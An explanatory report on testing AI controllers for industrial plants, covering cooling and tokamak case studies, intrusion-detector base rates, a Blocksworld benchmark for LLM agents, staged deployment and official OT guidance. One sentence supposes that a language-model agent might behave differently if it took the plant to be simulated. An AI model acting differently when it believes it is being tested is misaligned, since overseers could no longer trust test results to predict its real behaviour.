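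Later work has not settled whether simulators or records are the better starting point. Zhan et al. (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller on records and ran it in a production data centre. Over 2,000 hours of experiments, it saved 14% to 21% of cooling energy without breaking a safety limit. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) reports that a simulator-trained controller cut fan energy by 20% and water use by 4% in one pilot region, so Zhan et al.'s description of such controllers as "hardly deployable" in real data centres is too sweeping.

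### Plasma control on the TCV tokamak

*Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes a controller that was trained entirely in simulation and then ran unchanged on TCV, a tokamak in Switzerland. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold plasma, an extremely hot gas, for nuclear fusion research. The controller set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second.

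The team knew where its simulator was unreliable. They added the real equipment's delays, sensor noise and voltage errors to the simulation, and varied plasma properties they could not control within ranges taken from earlier experiments. When the controller entered conditions that the simulator represented badly, they penalized it or stopped the training run, so it learned to avoid those conditions.

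Teaching a controller to avoid conditions that a simulator models poorly takes less work than making the simulator accurate everywhere, and it should work for other agents that operate a plant. It doesn't work for evaluating an attacking agent, which may deliberately push the plant into those conditions.

Each experiment began with a conventional controller, which formed the plasma and handed over control at a set time. In the basic test, the root-mean-square error was 0.62 kiloamps for the plasma's current and 0.75 centimetres for its shape. The team had considered 5 kiloamps and 2 centimetres reasonable targets. The measured period lasted about a second, so the results don't cover wear or slow drift.

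In *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023) tried to fix the method's remaining drawbacks, including long training times and a tendency to settle slightly away from the target. In simulation, they improved shape accuracy by up to 65% and cut the time to learn new tasks to a third or less. They report that new experiments on TCV confirmed the simulated results. They also made the tolerance for solving the simulator's equations 10,000 times looser, which sped up training without significantly changing the simulated outcome. Extra numerical precision therefore doesn't necessarily make a simulator more useful for training.

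Leaving out delays can matter much more. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks* (2026) tested a controller that adjusts how fast different parts of the plasma rotate. The controller followed its targets noticeably better in simulation than on the real machine, where steady errors persisted. The simulation had smoother measurements and no equipment delays, and both differences made the simulated score too high, as one would expect for an operating agent.

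### Detectors and defending agents

None of these successes involves an agent that defends a network. Defence is harder to check because a real plant may go years without an attack, while a cooling controller gets a new energy reading every few minutes.

Researchers therefore rely on recorded or staged attacks. Alqahtani and Hammoudeh compare datasets used to train and test intrusion detectors. Their table lists simulations, physical set-ups and mixtures of the two as sources, but doesn't identify any dataset as a recording from a working plant. The same kinds of attack, such as false readings, replayed messages and floods of traffic, recur across the datasets. If researchers train a detector on part of such a dataset and test it on the rest, the test covers the same network and kinds of attack as the training. A high score is then weak evidence that the detector would recognise a new attack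 or work at another site.

A detector can become far less useful at a real plant even if it works exactly as well as it did in the test. Suppose it raises an alarm in 95% of the minutes that contain an attack and in 1% of the minutes that don't:

| | Test data | Waterworks over a year |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes with an attack | 100 of 1,000 | 60 of 525,600 |
| Correct alarms | 95 | 57 |
| False alarms | 9 | About 5,255 |
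| Share of alarms that are correct | 91% | 1% |

The staff would get about 14 false alarms a day. Irregular traffic at the real plant would probably raise the number further.

A defending agent's actions can have different effects in an emulated network than in a simulated one. A simple simulation may treat each computer as an entry in a table, and an order to isolate it may always work at once. An emulated network runs real operating systems, so the same order can be slow, fail, or cut off a service that another computer needs. A fair comparison would run the same agent unchanged in both networks and count interrupted services as well as stopped attacks. It would show whether isolating a controller stops a pump only if the emulated network included the pump.

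### Blocksworld and language-model agents

Tests of language models for industrial control can be very unlike a real plant. *Benchmark for Planning and Control with Large Language Model Agents* (Jobs, Vieira da Silva and colleagues, 2025) uses Blocksworld, a classic planning puzzle in which a robotic gripper rearranges stacks of blocks. Siemens supported the work, which is meant to compare agents for industrial automation.

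The agent used o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025. It tried 50 puzzles once each, ten in each of five categories:

| Category | Success rate | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 80% | 76 seconds |
| Some blocks have to move out of the way first | 70% | 290 seconds |
| Impossible | 100% | 125 seconds |
| Extra rules about block size | 70% | 732 seconds |
| Only the top two blocks of each stack visible | 60% | 676 seconds |

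With only ten puzzles per category, the differences between categories are uncertain. For six successes in ten, the 95% Wilson interval is 31% to 83%. The perfect score on impossible puzzles is also limited evidence of skill, because an agent that called every puzzle impossible would get the same score, and this agent sometimes called solvable puzzles impossible.

The benchmark gives the agent several advantages that a plant would not. The agent can check a whole plan before carrying it out, and it gets a clear explanation whenever it breaks a rule. Blocks don't slip, and stacks don't collapse while the agent is thinking. Jobs and colleagues leave disturbances and physical limits such as weight to future work. If the inlet valve stuck open at the example waterworks, the tank would overflow in about half the time the agent spent on an average puzzle with hidden blocks.

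A current model would probably score much higher, but because the test would be the same, the score still wouldn't show whether the model could run a plant. Blocksworld is useful for comparing how agents plan and for rejecting agents that can't follow simple rules.

Published trials of language-model agents controlling working plants are hard to find, and the successes of older controllers are only partial evidence of how these agents would perform. DeepMind's cooling controller could choose only 12 values, such as a water temperature or the number of pumps, each from a fixed range or list. A language-model agent with general software tools could do many things its designers never listed. It might also behave differently if it took the plant to be simulated, which is not a known problem with the older controllers.

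An owner could reduce the first difference by giving the language model only the same 12 settings. DeepMind's controller had about a minute to make each decision, so a language model may be fast enough for such a job, though it could not set a tokamak's coils 10,000 times a second.

### From recorded data to limited control

An owner can build up evidence about an agent in four stages. The Yokkaichi project went through a version of each. At the example waterworks, they would look like this:

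| Stage | What the agent does | What the owner can learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Proposes valve settings for last year's readings | How it handles faulty data and past incidents | What its own settings would have done |
| Running alongside operators | Proposes settings from live readings, with no effect on the valve | Whether it keeps up with current data, and when it disagrees with staff | What happens after several of its own decisions in a row |
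| Advice | Suggests settings that an operator may enter | What the accepted settings do to the real tank | What the rejected settings would have done |
| Limited control | Moves the valve within a narrow range, with a separate level switch | How agent and tank affect each other | Most rare events, and behaviour outside the range |

Replay can make a bad agent look competent, because the records contain the results of somebody else's decisions. Suppose the level once rose to 3.5 metres and an operator closed the valve. If the agent proposes leaving it open, the next reading still shows the level falling, and the agent makes its next choice from a safe position that the operator created. An owner should examine what the agent proposed at each moment, not just whether the replay ended well. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) makes a related criticism of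 cooling research, where studies rarely connect forecast accuracy to the energy actually saved.

Running the agent alongside operators exposes it to the faults and delays of live data, but when it disagrees with them, it is hard to tell whether it is wrong. The Yokkaichi controller's unfamiliar valve movements worried the staff but turned out to be sound. An owner who rejected every such movement would end up with an agent that only copies the staff. The owner can judge a disagreement by running both choices in a simulator, provided the simulator is accurate for those conditions.

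The advisory stage is the first in which the agent's choices affect the plant, but operators filter out many of the bad ones. Suppose 10 of the agent's 1,000 suggestions would cause trouble and the operators reject nine of them. The plant's records then show one problem in 991 accepted suggestions, or about 0.1%. The agent's own rate is 1%, which would be the plant's rate if the agent took control. The owner therefore needs to keep a record of the rejected suggestions and have someone assess them.

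Limited control removes the filter and allows a comparison like DeepMind's, in which the agent and the old controller take turns. The level switch has to use its own sensor and valve. If it shared the agent's sensor and that sensor read too low, the agent would overfill the tank without triggering the switch. The owner should also count how often the switch acts, because an agent that relies on it every week has little margin of safety, even if it never floods the floor.

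At each stage, the owner can write down the simulator's prediction before the trial starts, so that nobody can adjust it afterwards to fit what the real tank did. *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV* (Wang, Pau and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "predict-first experiments".

### How little a quiet trial says about rare events

A trial without accidents puts only a loose limit on how often accidents would happen. If each period carries the same independent probability *p* of an accident, the chance of seeing none in *n* periods is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an approximate upper limit with 95% confidence:

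p ≈ 3/n

By this rule, an agent that has run for 35 days without a serious problem could still cause one about every 12 days. Yokogawa reports almost a year without one, but its agent could still cause one about every four months. To show that an agent floods the floor less than once in 1,000 shifts, the waterworks would need 3,000 shifts without a flood, which would take about two years and nine months at three shifts a day. Showing that serious accidents happen less than once in ten years would take 30 years without one, or one year without one at 30 similar plants.

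Even these figures hold only if the agent and the plant stay the same. If the supplier replaces the language model halfway through, the earlier shifts are evidence about the new one only to the extent that the two models behave alike.

Simulation can help because testers can cause a rare fault as often as they like. The owner can then combine simulated results with the plant's maintenance records. Suppose the inlet valve sticks twice a year, the agent mishandles one simulated stuck valve in 50, and the level switch fails one time in 100:

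2 × 1/50 × 1/100 = 0.0004 floods a year

The estimate is therefore one flood in 2,500 years, which no trial could confirm directly. Its accuracy is limited by its least reliable input. If real valves stick more irregularly than simulated ones and the agent mishandles one stuck valve in five, the estimate becomes one flood in 250 years. If the same cause makes the valve stick and disables the switch, multiplying the numbers is wrong. The estimate also leaves out every fault that nobody thought to simulate.

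The owner can check some of these numbers with drills at the real plant. For example, staff could use a hand valve to imitate a stuck inlet while the tank is low and an operator stands ready to intervene. A few drills can't establish a rate of one in 50, but they can show that the simulated fault differs greatly from a real one.

### What official guidance asks of operators

The joint guidance on AI in OT from CISA and ASD's ACSC, CISA's Australian counterpart, recommends a similar progression. It advises owners to start on equipment built for testing, where a crude simulation is good enough for quick early trials, and then move to more realistic set-ups, including hardware-in-the-loop. They should continue testing in production only after "sufficient testing" elsewhere. The guidance is voluntary and doesn't specify how much testing is sufficient.

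DeepMind's trial with the building-controls company Trane would fit this sequence poorly because, without a good simulator, the AI did much of its learning on the real cooling plant. That was defensible because the old controller could take over within minutes and the likely harm was an overly warm building, but it would be much harder to defend at a chemical plant.

Under the guidance, owners should consider before any testing whether established technology would do the job. Its worked example is a system that predicts generator failures, with targets set in advance, including a 25% cut in downtime. Owners should also keep staff able to check the AI against other evidence, such as a separate sensor, and practised in running the plant by hand, since an operator who is out of practice is a weak safeguard.

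The agencies want owners to limit how much AI controls equipment without a human in the loop, because a problem can grow before anyone notices it. But an agent that changes settings every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, and an operator who has to approve each one will probably stop reading them. For AI that updates control logic, the agencies suggest using safety thresholds, other sensors or changes of state to trigger human intervention, which seems more workable than approving every change.

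The guidance also recommends that plants send data out to an AI system without giving it lasting access to the control network. An agent that only advises can work this way, with a person entering its suggestions, but one that controls a valve from outside the plant needs a connection into the network, which an intruder could also use. Moving from advice to control therefore calls for a new security assessment as well as better evidence about the agent.

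Owners should add the AI's possible failures to their existing procedures for functional safety, the part of protection against physical harm that depends on equipment working correctly. The guidance cites the international standard IEC 61508 for this definition but warns that AI systems may not meet critical infrastructure's strict safety standards. It also says that current international AI standards mostly address office IT. An owner therefore can't rely on a certificate to decide whether an agent is safe to run, just as passing a simulator test alone did not qualify nuclear operators.

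The most practical request is for thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. The waterworks might take control of the valve from the agent whenever the level falls below 2.8 metres or rises above 3.2 metres, a reading is more than a minute old, or two level sensors differ by more than 5 centimetres. Staff could test each of these rules on the real tank in an afternoon, without waiting for a fault.
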